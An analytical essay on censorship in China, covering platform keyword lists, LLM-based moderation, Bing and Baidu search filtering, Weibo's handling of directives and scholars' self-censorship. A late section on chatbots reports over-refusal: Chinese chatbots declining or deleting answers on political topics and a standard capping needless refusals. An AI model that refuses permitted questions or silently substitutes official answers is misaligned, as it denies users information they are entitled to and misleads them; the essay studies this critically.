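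Individual reviewers do not always follow the company's interests. According to Murong, Liu Lipeng spent four months in 2013 releasing thousands of posts at a time with a single click, and secretly restored accounts that Weibo had frozen. He thought he would be fired at worst, and he was leaving anyway. Some of his colleagues did more than their jobs required and searched for dissidents. In May 2013 managers had to tell reviewers to leave alone posts unrelated to politics or pornography.

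### Whose keywords are they?

Researchers can compare companies' lists of banned words to check whether officials gave every company the same list, which would leave companies little to decide. Some apps keep the list on the user's device, either built into the program or downloaded from the company. Researchers can take these programs apart, decrypt the list if necessary and read all of it, without having to guess which words to test.

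In 2015 Knockel and colleagues extracted keyword lists from four video platforms, YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua, which people used mainly to broadcast themselves singing karaoke. They combined these with lists from earlier studies of chat programs. They describe a dataset of 42 lists containing 17,547 different keywords.

Knockel and colleagues measured how similar two keyword lists were by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. Two lists of 100 words that share 20 would score 20/180, or about 11 per cent. This measure can hide copying when one list is much longer than the other. GuaGua had 58 keywords and YY's longest list had more than 13,000, so they would have scored below half a per cent even if YY had copied all of GuaGua's words. The researchers therefore also checked what share of each list appeared in the other.

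On both measures, lists from different companies had little in common. The one exception was GuaGua, whose list was almost identical to a list in a Sina chat program from around 2004. GuaGua's founders had worked at Sina, so they may have brought the list with them.

All four companies' lists covered sex, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the names of Communist Party officials. This fits a system in which officials indicate the topics and companies choose the words. Some blocked terms, such as the names of competing platforms, had nothing to do with the state. Other filters were crude. If a message on 9158 contained six or more English letters, the app replaced all of them with asterisks, probably to stop people posting web addresses.

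Four platforms were too few to test other explanations, such as different instructions from different local governments. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017), in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, therefore studied games, which often filter players' chat and user names. They searched two samples of popular games for keyword lists and found 132 lists in the first and 167 in the second. In total, they collected 183,111 different keywords from more than 200 games.

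For every pair of lists they calculated a similarity score, based on the words the two had in common. They then tested whether pairs with the same developer, for example, tended to score higher than other pairs. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| What the games had in common | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |
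| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Publisher's city | −0.01 | – |
| Developer's city | −0.01 | – |
| Genre | −0.01 | – |

Only a shared developer or publisher predicted similarity in both samples. The developer seems to matter more. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, has published a machine-written summary of the paper. According to that summary, the publisher's effect shrank to 0.05 and 0.06 once the researchers accounted for shared developers. The developer's effect remained at about 0.10 and 0.13.

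These correlations are statistically solid but small, so most of the variation between lists has other causes, which may include copying. The same summary describes odd formatting in some lists that goes back to a list leaked in 2004 from QQ, Tencent's messaging program, and suggests that developers passed lists around informally. A company that copies a rival's list also copies the words the rival added out of caution, which no official ever asked anyone to block.

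*Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), a summary by Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group behind the research, notes that game companies had to submit their keyword lists to regulators. A developer who wanted quick approval had a reason to make the list long, since a regulator was more likely to object to a missing word than to an unnecessary one.

WeChat keeps its list of blocked terms on its own servers, so researchers have to discover them by sending messages. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, did this around the Communist Party Congress of October 2017. They sent news articles from a Canadian account to a group chat that included a Chinese account. If an article failed to arrive, they kept shortening it until they found the smallest combination of words that WeChat would block.

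Ruan and colleagues found 531 keyword combinations related to the congress that WeChat blocked. Some were critical of the leadership, but others were neutral references to government policies or the Party's own ideas, so the filter could also have blocked praise. About a year later, WeChat had stopped blocking 75.7 per cent of them. The company appears to have censored more cautiously when a mistake would be most dangerous, then relaxed afterwards. The tests cannot rule out that officials requested some of the blocks, although the researchers doubt that such broad censorship always served the government's aims.

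### Review by language models

Software now does much more of the censoring. In October 2024 the Chinese-language outlet Mang Mang interviewed a moderator at the company that runs China's largest search engine, and ChinaFile published the interview in English. He said that AI blocked a lot of content before he and his colleagues could see it. Moderators still had to recognise coded language, and when he discovered a new term, managers added it to the automatic filter.

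The rules had not become much clearer for the people applying them. Managers gave the moderator "vague examples" of what to remove and never showed him the policy behind them. Around the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, the company checked posts before they appeared rather than afterwards, and banned even praise for the army. He once argued with his bosses about a user's question about why Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, had not had Mao Zedong assassinated. He thought the post was harmless, but they made him delete it.

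The moderator still described his company's software as filtering by keyword. A large language model can judge what a post means, even if it contains no sensitive words. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* reports on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that flags sensitive content, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help from someone describing how corrupt police extort money from entrepreneurs. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset sorts content into 38 categories, among them culture and sports. Its exact origin is unknown, so it is weak evidence of what any particular platform does.

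More accurate software could in principle spare many lawful posts. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million daily posts are banned, and that its software catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If the platform removes everything flagged, it removes 9,990 lawful posts and 990 banned ones, or about ten lawful posts for every banned one. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, the platform would remove about one lawful post for every banned one.

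The company might prefer to use a better model to catch the last ten banned posts rather than to reduce false alarms. Eliminating the false alarms would save 8,991 lawful posts, so catching those ten is worth more only if each missed banned post does the company over about 900 times as much harm as a lost lawful post. A company that fears closure might well think it does. Cheap automated reading also lets a platform check the posts that reviewers never see, which were the great majority at Weibo, so some lawful posts that used to escape notice would disappear.

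Chatbot companies have to censor their chatbots' answers as well as what users type. They train the models to refuse sensitive questions. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that such refusals may not be reliable enough for strict controls. Many services therefore add a separate filter. Batke and Edelson describe a DeepSeek chatbot that sometimes gives an answer, deletes it seconds later and suggests talking about something else.

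It is not clear how many human reviewers language models will replace. The Human Rights Foundation funded *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, and lists among the report's key findings that language models are automating censorship and that Chinese models censor images as well as text. But a study of more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work from 2015 to 2022, cited by Batke and Edelson, found no sign that earlier improvements in software had significantly affected hiring. If a company does replace reviewers with a model trained on the posts they removed, the model will also learn to remove lawful posts like those they deleted just to be safe.

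## Do companies censor more than the state demands?

Chinese platforms have a reason to remove lawful posts if they fear closure, but also to leave banned posts up if they fear losing users. To find out which a company does more, researchers would need to compare what it removed with what the authorities wanted removed. Tests and leaks often reveal the company's removals, but the authorities' demands are mostly secret, so researchers need some other baseline.

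Some studies compare companies that operate under the same published rules, such as Baidu and Bing, which both run search engines in China. If one blocks much more than the other, they probably aren't both doing exactly what the state wants. But the stricter company may be censoring more than the state demands, the more lenient one may be censoring less, or officials may have asked them for different things. The comparison also misses any excess censorship that all companies share.

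Leaked directives are better for detecting disobedience, because each contains a specific order and a researcher can check whether the company followed it. They are a poor way to detect censorship beyond what the state demands, because they cover only some of its demands. If Weibo removed a post that no directive mentioned, it may have been applying the published rules, or the vague guidance that its government-relations specialist brought back from meetings.

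Researchers can also compare what a company blocks with what state media publish. A phrase that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has printed can hardly be illegal in itself, so a company that blocks it looks too cautious. However, the Chinese state often lets its own media discuss topics that it doesn't want ordinary people to discuss. After the 2011 attack on a police station in Xinjiang, Weibo allowed reposts of official news about it but censored criticism of the police.

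### Bing and Baidu

Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), the most detailed comparison of companies, covers search on eight services available in China. Seven are Chinese: the web search engines Baidu and Sogou, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao, the video platforms Bilibili and Douyin, the online shop Jingdong, and Weibo. The eighth is Microsoft's Bing, the only major foreign web search engine still accessible in China.

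When a search returns nothing, the service may have censored it, or there may have been nothing to find. To tell these cases apart, Citizen Lab used searches that should always return something. On Bing, for example, it searched for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or the text being tested. Plenty of pages contain "microsoft", so an empty result meant that the text had triggered a block. A program then narrowed the text down to the exact words that triggered the block, as in the earlier WeChat tests, and repeated the test twice over the next few hours.

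Some searches returned results, but only from approved sources. Citizen Lab calls this soft censorship, as opposed to hard censorship, which returns nothing. A web search engine that soft-censors a query shows mainly state media and government websites, while Weibo and Douyin show only posts from verified accounts. To detect it, the researchers repeated their searches but asked only for results from a source unlikely to be approved, such as microsoft.com.

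They tested the names of 18,863 notable people, taken from Wikipedia, and 505,903 keywords that earlier researchers had found on other Chinese blocklists. The keywords led to 60,774 different rules across the services, where a rule is a word or combination of words that triggers a block. (Douyin kept banning the researchers' tests, so it is missing from this count.)

Among the web search engines, Bing restricted the fewest names, 189, compared with 219 on Baidu and 282 on Sogou. Baidu also had more rules than Bing, but one rule can cover far more searches than another. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character 习, Xi Jinping's surname, and many of them were puns or insults. Bing had only one, which covered every search containing the character. The same character appears in the ordinary Chinese words for "study" and "habit", so Bing's rule, applied literally, would limit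 a search about study habits to approved sources. The rule may not always have worked that way, because the characters around a keyword sometimes affected whether Bing blocked it.

To allow for differences like this, Citizen Lab estimated how many web pages contained the words in each rule. By this measure, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall. Baidu censored more material about sex, illegal goods and other crimes, while Bing censored more about politics and religion. Bing also tended to show results from fewer sources when it soft-censored a name. It used one list of 92 approved websites for every name in the test, whereas Baidu mainly used either a list of about 70 or one of about 300.

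The estimate has weaknesses. It counts web pages rather than the searches people in China make, and a rule that covers millions of pages may rarely affect anyone. The researchers counted pages with the Canadian version of Bing. They also took their test keywords from the blocklists of other products, so they may have missed rules that only one company uses.

### How much of this is excess?

Some blocks almost certainly went further than anyone in government wanted. Weibo restricted searches for Henryk Wieniawski, a Polish violinist who died in 1880, because the Chinese spelling of his name contains the characters for "Winnie", as in Winnie-the-Pooh. It restricted the Hong Kong musician DoughBoy because his name contains "GHB", an illegal drug. This over-compliance came from crude filters rather than a judgement that the violinist was risky.

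A company can avoid most accidental blocks if it wants to. Douyin restricted slightly more names than Weibo for political reasons, yet Citizen Lab found no accidental blocks there, because Douyin's rules were more specific. Weibo could therefore have censored as many political names with narrower rules, but broad ones may have been easier to write.

Other rules had nothing to do with the state. Jingdong, for example, blocked a rude nickname for itself that translates as "Dog East". Batke and Edelson would call this content moderation, because they reserve "censorship" for removals that the government requests, formally or informally, under threat of real consequences. Counting all of a company's rules as censorship would overstate how far it obeys the state.

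Similarities between companies' censorship can also suggest a state order. Baidu and Sogou hard-censored the same two of the 18,863 names and no others. One was Xi Jinping's daughter. The other was Xu Xiaodong, a mixed martial artist critical of the government, who is much less well known than many of the people whose names the companies only soft-censored. The two companies probably didn't pick him independently. A directive would explain the match, but so would one company copying the other's list.

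The best evidence that Bing censors more than the state demands dates from March 2014, when GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, published the findings of a researcher called Xia Chu, who had run more than 30,000 searches on Bing from inside and outside China. According to GreatFire's *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*, Bing showed no results for 139 terms, never showed 329 websites to users in China, and blocked at least 1,593 individual web addresses.

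Some company censorship may have added little to what the state already blocked. Bing, for instance, hid pages about property and sport on the *New York Times* website, but China's firewall had blocked the whole site since 2012, so most users could not have opened those pages.

Bing's censorship of material hosted inside China is stronger evidence that it hid more than the state demanded. GreatFire listed 236 Bing rules against content on 16 Chinese sites, including blogs, video services and Baidu's encyclopedia. One rule hid the entire blog of He Weifang, a pro-democracy law professor at Peking University. NetEase, a large Chinese company that was liable for everything it carried, hosted the blog, and Baidu showed it in its results. If the authorities had wanted the blog to disappear, they could have told NetEase to delete it. They might still have asked only Bing to hide it, but that would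 have been an odd way to suppress something that anyone in China could read.

Bing also hid the entire Japanese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish editions of Wikipedia. Microsoft lifted all five blocks within weeks of GreatFire asking about them. It told The Next Web that its policy was to remove results "as narrowly as possible to comply with Chinese law" (*New research claims that Microsoft's Bing censors heavily within China*, 2014). Since Microsoft could restore the five editions so quickly, the law had probably not required it to hide them. It left the other 324 website blocks in place, and may have had orders for some of those.

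Microsoft gave a stronger defence ten years later, telling The Register that Bing was "the least censored search engine in China" and that it censored a result only in response to a narrow legal order. Its head of communications, Frank Shaw, said in a statement quoted in Neowin's *New report claims to have info on Microsoft's censorship of Bing* that the company regularly pushed back against orders based on a misreading of Chinese rules. He added that if Microsoft left the market, people in China would lose information they could get only through Bing.

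This is difficult to reconcile with a rule against every search containing 习. If an order required that rule, the order was hardly narrow, and either Baidu disobeyed it or officials had given it only to Microsoft. If no order required it, Microsoft censored more than it had to. Citizen Lab's measurements cannot show which is true. Microsoft's statement could still be accurate about the number of websites Bing makes available, which Citizen Lab did not measure. When the 2023 study came out, a Microsoft spokesperson told Fox News that the company had not yet been able to fully analyse the findings.

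Translation services show a similar difference. According to Lantern, a 2024 study of five of them found 11,634 censorship rules in total. All five automatically left out sensitive content, and only Alibaba's displayed a notice. Chiu (2024), writing for the technology news site Rest of World, reports that Bing's translator produced no output if a text mentioned Xi Jinping at all, and that it censored more than its Chinese competitors.

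Experts told Chiu that Chinese technology companies had a motive to censor less severely. They need Chinese users, and a search engine that hides too much will lose them. Microsoft earns most of its money outside China, so it loses less if it annoys users there, while trouble with the regulator could affect its other business in the country. Microsoft may also know less about what officials will tolerate. A company that is unsure which searches about Xi are dangerous can restrict them all instead of finding out.

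Broad rules may also do harm outside China. In spring 2021, shortly before the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, users in the United States and Europe found that Bing showed no pictures of "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989. Microsoft blamed "accidental human error", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024). Whatever the cause, China's rules did not require Microsoft to hide the pictures from people in Europe.

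### Insiders can afford to say more

If companies are too careful because they do not know the limits, people with good government connections should be less careful than people without them. Dimitar Gueorguiev, Li Shao and Charles Crabtree tested this in *Blurring the Lines* (2017), using online surveys and what they call virtual field experiments. According to Shao's summary in *Media Censorship*, they found that private media and people without political connections censored themselves more than state media and people with ties to the state. This was true of journalists, ordinary internet users and even censors.

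Gueorguiev and his co-authors explain this result by arguing that outsiders know less than people who work for the state about what is off limits. Suppose an editor has ten articles, one of which would get her into trouble. If a friend in the propaganda department can tell her which one, she drops it and publishes the other nine. Without such a friend, she might drop the five that look doubtful, at least four of which would have been safe. This fits Hassid's observation about the influence of well-connected editors in Chinese newsrooms.

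But connections can reduce punishment as well as provide information. A state newspaper that makes a mistake may get a reprimand where a private website would lose its licence. In that case, state media would be bolder even if everyone knew exactly where the limits were. People with ties to the state may also have milder opinions, and so less to hold back.

A researcher could test these explanations by giving journalists at both kinds of outlet reliable information about what was safe to publish. If ignorance explains the difference, private outlets should become as bold as state outlets. If state outlets are bolder because they face lighter punishment, the difference should remain. Under either explanation, the finding makes it more likely that private companies over-comply, because they handle nearly all of what Chinese people post online and are more cautious by this measure.

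An experiment in Russia gives more direct evidence that private media restrict harmless material. Beazer, Crabtree and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Private Actors Engage in Censorship*, submitted advertisements to private media firms to see which advertisements they would refuse. The firms censored those with anti-government language, and also those that called on people to act together for a non-political purpose.

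The researchers wrote the advertisements themselves, so they could change the wording and keep other things the same. The firms are therefore unlikely to have objected only to the customer or the price. Refusing the non-political advertisements was less clearly over-compliance, since a firm might reasonably fear that officials would treat any crowd as a potential protest. The Russian government did not reveal what it would have punished, so this experiment also lacks a clear baseline for measuring over-compliance.

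### The directives Weibo ignored

Most of the evidence that companies censor less than the state demands comes from inside Weibo. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, analysed leaked company documents, probably the logs that Liu Lipeng made public, and found that Weibo disobeyed 16 per cent of government directives. It did so mainly because it worried about censoring more strictly than its rival Tencent.

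Miller's evidence that the company censored less than the state demanded is stronger than Citizen Lab's evidence that companies censor more, because Miller could see both what officials asked for and how the company responded. The company disobeyed about one explicit order in six, so it clearly did not put pleasing the government above everything else.

The 16 per cent figure, however, counts directives rather than posts. An order to hide a famous person's name counts the same as an order to delete one complaint about a local factory, though it affects far more people. The figure also excludes posts that Weibo removed without a directive, so Weibo could have ignored one order in six and still deleted thousands of lawful posts a day through its keyword filter. It kept the outdated code word "McDonald's" on its keyword list in the same period that it was disobeying directives. A company can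 therefore over-comply and under-comply at the same time, and it makes little sense to subtract one from the other.

Disobeying a directive also probably did not always mean defying "the state". Miller found that divisions within the Chinese government made the problem worse. Many offices sent Weibo orders, and some had little power over it. When Weibo ignored a minor ministry, it may have judged, correctly, that nothing would happen, and its behavior may have been acceptable to the officials who could close it down.

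A 2019 report from CIMA, an American organisation that studies support for independent media, similarly argued that competition had led China's privately financed platforms to subtly shield their users from some kinds of censorship.

According to ProMarket's *Zhenqi Jessie Liu*, the economist studied three major Chinese social networks and found that tolerating small, relatively free platforms helps the government control social media as a whole. If so, the government has chosen to tolerate some of the apparent disobedience by small companies.

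### Why so much criticism survives

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tried to explain which complaints about the government survive on Chinese social media. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, soon after people wrote them, and later found that about 13 per cent had disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the state, its leaders or its policies were no more likely to disappear than posts without such criticism, a finding that surprised other researchers and that ChinaFile's *Political Mobilization* summarises.

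Censorship depended on whether a post might help bring a crowd together. In March 2011, after the nuclear accident in Fukushima, Japan, a rumour spread that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers in parts of China rushed to buy it. Websites removed a large share of posts about the salt, even though the rumour had nothing to do with the government.

King, Pan and Roberts followed this up with an experiment, published in 2014, in which they submitted their own posts to Chinese sites and watched what happened to them. According to Circumvention Corpus, a collection of summaries of research on internet censorship, sites removed posts about real-world collective action whether they supported the government or opposed it.

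King, Pan and Roberts took the removal of posts from Chinese sites, including posts that supported the government, as evidence of what the leadership wanted. They concluded that it feared crowds more than criticism. This is a reasonable way to study the leadership's aims, but it assumes that the companies did roughly as they were told. Researchers who want to know how far companies obeyed cannot use the same removals to work out what the orders were. If a company removes a patriotic post about a protest, researchers cannot tell from the removal alone whether an official wanted it gone or the company was being careful.

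Shao asked censors more directly, in a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They were inclined to block challenges to the Party's right to rule and to tolerate complaints about poor public services. When a complaint also challenged the Party, they were far more likely to block it. This result is consistent with King, Pan and Roberts's finding that criticism alone is often safe, but it suggests that some kinds of criticism are not. The sample is small, and people may not behave at work the way they answer a survey.

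The tolerance of criticism seen on public microblogs may not extend to private groups. In *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, Ji and Bowersox (2022) ran an experiment on WeChat, where people mostly talk to friends and in group chats, and found that censors were equally hostile to criticism of the government and calls for collective action. What the state permits on public microblogs may therefore be a poor baseline for judging a messaging app.

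Criticism might survive for at least three reasons. Companies may be disobeying orders because they want to keep their users, as Miller argues. Censors may also fail to find it, since reviewers at Weibo read only a small fraction of the posts. Or the government may want it to stay.

Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models how the central government censors investigative journalism. The government wants to learn about corrupt local officials and wants those officials to fear exposure, but too much bad news at once could convince people that the whole system is rotten and lead to an uprising. In the model, the government does best by allowing some reports about local officials and suppressing others, and by allowing fewer when the public is already angry.

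Suppose reporters uncover ten local scandals a year, and unrest will follow if people read about more than six. The government therefore allows six reports. A corrupt official then has a 60 per cent chance of exposure, which gives him some reason to behave, and readers cannot tell whether there were six scandals or ten. If a recession makes people angrier, so that more than two reports would cause unrest, the government allows only two.

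In this model, censorship is deliberately incomplete. A company that removed all complaints about local officials would work against the central government, which would learn less about those officials. It might please the officials themselves, who tend to want such complaints removed. ChinaFile's *Meatspace* describes the same conflict in practice. The central government may see some advantage in leaving up posts that local offices report, because people can vent frustration without threatening the regime. A company can therefore remove more than Beijing wants while following a mayor's orders.

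Lorentzen's model assumes a government that adjusts its censorship skilfully. Shao and the political scientist Rongbin Han found that the level of control in China rose and fell with events such as official anniversaries, changes of leadership and outside shocks. They describe many of the adjustments as mechanical rather than well judged. The government may well see some benefit in public criticism, but it may not have worked out how much to allow.

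### How old is the evidence?

Much of the evidence for disobedience and tolerance comes from 2011 to 2014. King, Pan and Roberts collected their posts in 2011, Lorentzen's article appeared in 2014, and the leaked Weibo logs end that year. The Cyberspace Administration became the main regulator only in 2014, so the companies in these studies worked under a more divided system than companies do now. If a divided government makes disobedience easier, as Miller found, platforms probably disobey less today.

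Tencent closed its microblog in 2020, so Weibo no longer has to worry about being stricter than that rival. It still competes with Douyin and other apps for people's time, and it may watch them in the same way, but nobody has published a set of internal documents from the 2020s that would show whether it does.

Regulators have also become better at checking compliance. The automated system commissioned in 2020, for example, plants illicit posts to see how platforms respond. Ordinary users now censor each other too. In *‘I Am Patriotic, but. . .’*, Zhang, Pu and Fang (2025) describe Chinese social media as increasingly intolerant because of the state, the platforms and "mob censorship" by other users. People now often declare their patriotism before they criticise anything.

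These changes all suggest that the old figures overstate how much companies get away with today. They don't show that companies now censor more than the state wants, because the state probably wants more censorship too. A platform that deletes twice as many posts as it did in 2012 may be exceeding the state's demands by more, or those demands may have grown.

The evidence that companies censor more than the state demands is newer. Citizen Lab ran its main tests in late 2022 and early 2023, and the study of translation services followed in 2024. But this evidence mostly concerns one foreign company and search and translation services, while the evidence that companies disobey the state concerns how a Chinese company handles users' posts. The two sets of findings don't contradict each other, because no one has applied both kinds of test to the same company at the same time.

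### Chatbots that refuse too much

A chatbot company can easily stay out of trouble by having its chatbot refuse any question that sounds political. Chinese chatbots refuse some questions. For example, one of DeepSeek's declined to discuss the Tiananmen massacre or an invasion of Taiwan, replying that it was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet". Batke and Edelson quote researchers who called the version DeepSeek released in May 2025 its "most strictly-controlled" so far.

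The separate filter that Chinese companies add to their chatbots operates only on servers in China, so the same model answers more freely abroad. Researchers can therefore distinguish what a company has trained into a model from what it adds for the Chinese market. Batke and Edelson report that some models give censored or heavily biased answers wherever they run. The rules are meant for the Chinese market, so giving such answers to users in Europe may also go beyond what the state demands, unless officials care about what Chinese models tell foreigners.

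Companies in China must register their chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out the tests a company should run before registering. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Unlike the rules for social media, the 2024 document sets numerical limits on how often a chatbot may answer questions it should refuse and how often it may refuse questions it should answer.

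The company has to prepare at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the sample from the second. In a separate test of the chatbot's answers, at least 90 per cent of those sampled have to be acceptable.

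The test of questions that a chatbot should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history, and heroes and martyrs, among other subjects. A cautious company would most want its chatbot to say nothing about these subjects. But a chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would fail this test, even though it would easily pass the test for forbidden questions.

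A social media platform usually loses little by removing a lawful post, but refusing too many safe questions can hinder a chatbot company's registration. The limit on needless refusals therefore gives the company a reason to spend money on telling safe questions from dangerous ones, an expense a platform might avoid by deleting anything doubtful.

The standard still allows a lot of excess censorship. Suppose that a chatbot only just meets both limits, and that 1 per cent of its users' questions are ones it should refuse. Out of 10,000 questions, it would correctly refuse 95 of the 100 it should refuse and wrongly refuse 495 of the other 9,900, so about 84 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. The company also writes its own test questions. It can meet the history requirement with questions about the Tang dynasty, which would show little about how the chatbot handles the Cultural Revolution.

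Limiting a chatbot's refusals does not protect criticism, because its answers still have to be acceptable to the state. If someone asks why a policy failed, the chatbot can recite the official explanation instead of refusing. The user may learn no more than from a refusal, and may not realise anything is missing. So the company may let its chatbot answer more questions but be more cautious about the content of the answers, which the test for refusals doesn't measure.

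Even so, the standard is strong evidence that the Chinese authorities do not always welcome extra caution. They want chatbots that people will use, and they probably want those chatbots to give the official view of Chinese history rather than no view. They were also able to set a limit on excessive caution that a company can check before it launches a product. Regulators could also test for over-removal on social media, for example by planting harmless posts among illicit ones and failing platforms that delete too many of the harmless ones.

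## Scholars who study China

Much of the evidence on self-censorship in China studies comes from asking scholars about it, because an article that a scholar decides not to write leaves nothing to test. With a search engine, researchers can test for censorship directly by sending thousands of queries to see what it blocks.

*Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) reported the first systematic survey on the subject. Greitens and Truex, two American political scientists, looked for social scientists, including historians, who worked in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Hong Kong. They collected names from sources such as the Association for Asian Studies' membership, conference programmes and recent issues of *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal in the field. In May 2018 they emailed 1,967 people, and 562 (28.6 per cent) completed the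 survey. About a third of the respondents were political scientists and another third historians, and 64 per cent worked in the United States.

### What the scholars had experienced

Greitens and Truex asked about 13 kinds of repressive experience in the previous ten years. Most respondents, 57 per cent, reported none. The others had most often had trouble with archives:

| Experience | Share of respondents |
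|---|---|
| An archive refused access, or withheld material | 21% (26% of those who use archives) |
| Interviewees withdrew without explanation | 17% of those who do interviews or observe people |
| Someone contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about the scholar's work | 12% |
| The authorities interviewed the scholar ("invited to tea") | 9% |
| Difficulty getting a visa | 5% (not counting Chinese citizens) |
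| Brief detention or physical intimidation | 2.5% |
| The scholar believed there was a ban on their entering China | 2.1% |
| Officials confiscated a computer or research materials | About 2% |

Scholars who could not get a document or a visa often could not tell whether the reason was political. Archivists rarely called a document sensitive. They usually said it was being digitised, although junior staff sometimes admitted that it was available, but not to foreigners. Consulates also avoided refusing visas outright. Some never decided on an application, so the applicant had no refusal to question.

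Scholars who worked on ethnic minorities, religion or human rights were more likely than others to have visa trouble, but some who worked on the environment or gender had it too. Many who studied the obviously risky subjects had none. Greitens and Truex suggest that refusing someone a single visa may restrain them more than banning them permanently, since a banned scholar has little left to lose. Perry Link says much the same about himself.

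### Guessing that a topic is sensitive

Sixty-seven per cent of the respondents thought their own research was sensitive, including 14 per cent who called it "very sensitive". Yet 68 per cent had never had any direct indication of this from the Chinese government. These percentages add up to 135, so at least 35 per cent of respondents believed their work was sensitive although no official had told them so.

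The scholars had drawn this conclusion from hints. One had heard it "through the grapevine". Another had met resistance in provincial archives and could not tell whether the staff objected to the topic, disliked foreigners or did not want the extra work. Officials were also more likely to warn a scholar's Chinese colleague than the scholar. An indirect warning is hard to question, and it reminds the scholar that someone else may suffer for a mistake. Greitens and Truex compare the effect to the control parables that circulate among Chinese journalists.

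The scholars may still have been right. Someone who studies protest in Tibet can know that the subject is sensitive without being told by an official. The contrast between the two figures is good evidence that many scholars rely on guesswork, but it does not show how accurate their guesses are.

### What they did about it

Nearly half of the respondents (48.9 per cent) had used different language to describe a project while in China. Fewer had shifted a project's focus to something less sensitive (23.7 per cent) or decided not to pursue a project because of its sensitivity (15.5 per cent). Only 1.6 per cent had published anonymously.

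The most common of these precautions probably does the least damage to research. A political scientist who tells a county official that she is studying village governance rather than protests can still publish a book about protests, which she could not do if she dropped the project.

Anthropologists were the most likely to have dropped a project (27.9 per cent) and historians the least likely (8.2 per cent), even though 41 per cent of historians had been unable to see some archival material. This may be because historians can often find another archive, sometimes in another country, while anthropologists depend on living people who could get into trouble. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were about twice as likely as full professors to have shifted a project's focus, but the survey included only 70 of them.

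A third of the respondents knew someone else who had dropped a project, about twice the share who had done so themselves. One would expect this gap even if everybody answered honestly, so it does not show that respondents were hiding their own self-censorship. If 15.5 per cent of scholars have dropped a project, anyone who knows the full history of three randomly chosen colleagues has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.845^3) of knowing at least one who has.

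The low rates of repression come from scholars who had already taken precautions, so they don't show that those who dropped projects were too cautious. Suppose that 100 scholars each have an idea for a project. For 80 of them the risk of a police interview is 2.5 per cent, and for the other 20 it is 40 per cent. If 15 of the 20 drop their ideas, the police will on average interview two of the 80 and two of the remaining five. That is only 4 per cent of the 100 scholars, even though the 15 who gave up were right to think that their projects were dangerous.

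Researchers would need to know what happened to others who went ahead with very similar work to find out whether a scholar over-complied. Many scholars of religion and ethnicity had no trouble, which is some evidence that others could have studied these subjects too. But those scholars may have chosen safer questions or places than the ones their colleagues avoided.

Most respondents said that self-censorship was a problem or concern in China studies. Greitens and Truex put the share at 68 per cent in their introduction and 70 per cent in their results. Only 7 per cent disagreed. Many respondents nevertheless wrote that they did not censor themselves.

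### After 2018

None of the respondents who described being detained reported physical harm or long imprisonment. In December 2018, a few months after the survey closed, Chinese authorities detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Greitens and Truex noted the concern that the detentions might signal a change.

In *Researching China in Hard Times* (January 2024), Truex conceded that the survey had a short "shelf life". The pandemic had kept most foreign researchers out of China until the end of 2022. New security rules had increased the risk that scholars would face heavy penalties just for collecting or sending data, and the government was restricting foreign access to basic statistics and Chinese academic journals. People were less willing to give interviews to researchers from Western universities, and those who did were more guarded. Truex expected that a dissertation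 that would once have used a hundred interviews with officials might now have to rely on a couple of dozen.

Some of these losses are not self-censorship, since a scholar who cannot find anyone to interview has not held anything back. But Truex also wrote that scholars "no longer know where the boundaries are" and would have to test them again. If scholars are less sure where the limit is and expect heavier penalties for crossing it, the models of deterrence predict that they will stay further from it than they did in 2018. Truex himself called the accusation that the field was guilty of self-censorship a "false narrative".

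### A survey in Japan

In *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2018 questionnaire for scholars in Japan. In March 2025 they reached 574 people and received 362 valid replies (63.1 per cent). Nearly half of these scholars worked in history, literature or philosophy, so many of them studied old texts and had no need to question anyone in China.

Of the scholars, 27.1 per cent had met at least one obstacle while doing research, and 21.8 per cent had faced interference with a talk or publication in China. Some received warnings while in Japan. A Chinese diplomat told one political scientist which places the scholar had visited and whom they had met.

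The scholars in Japan had taken fewer precautions than those in the 2018 survey:

| Precaution | 2018 survey | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Described a project differently | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Made a project less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Dropped a project | 15.5% | 10.5% |

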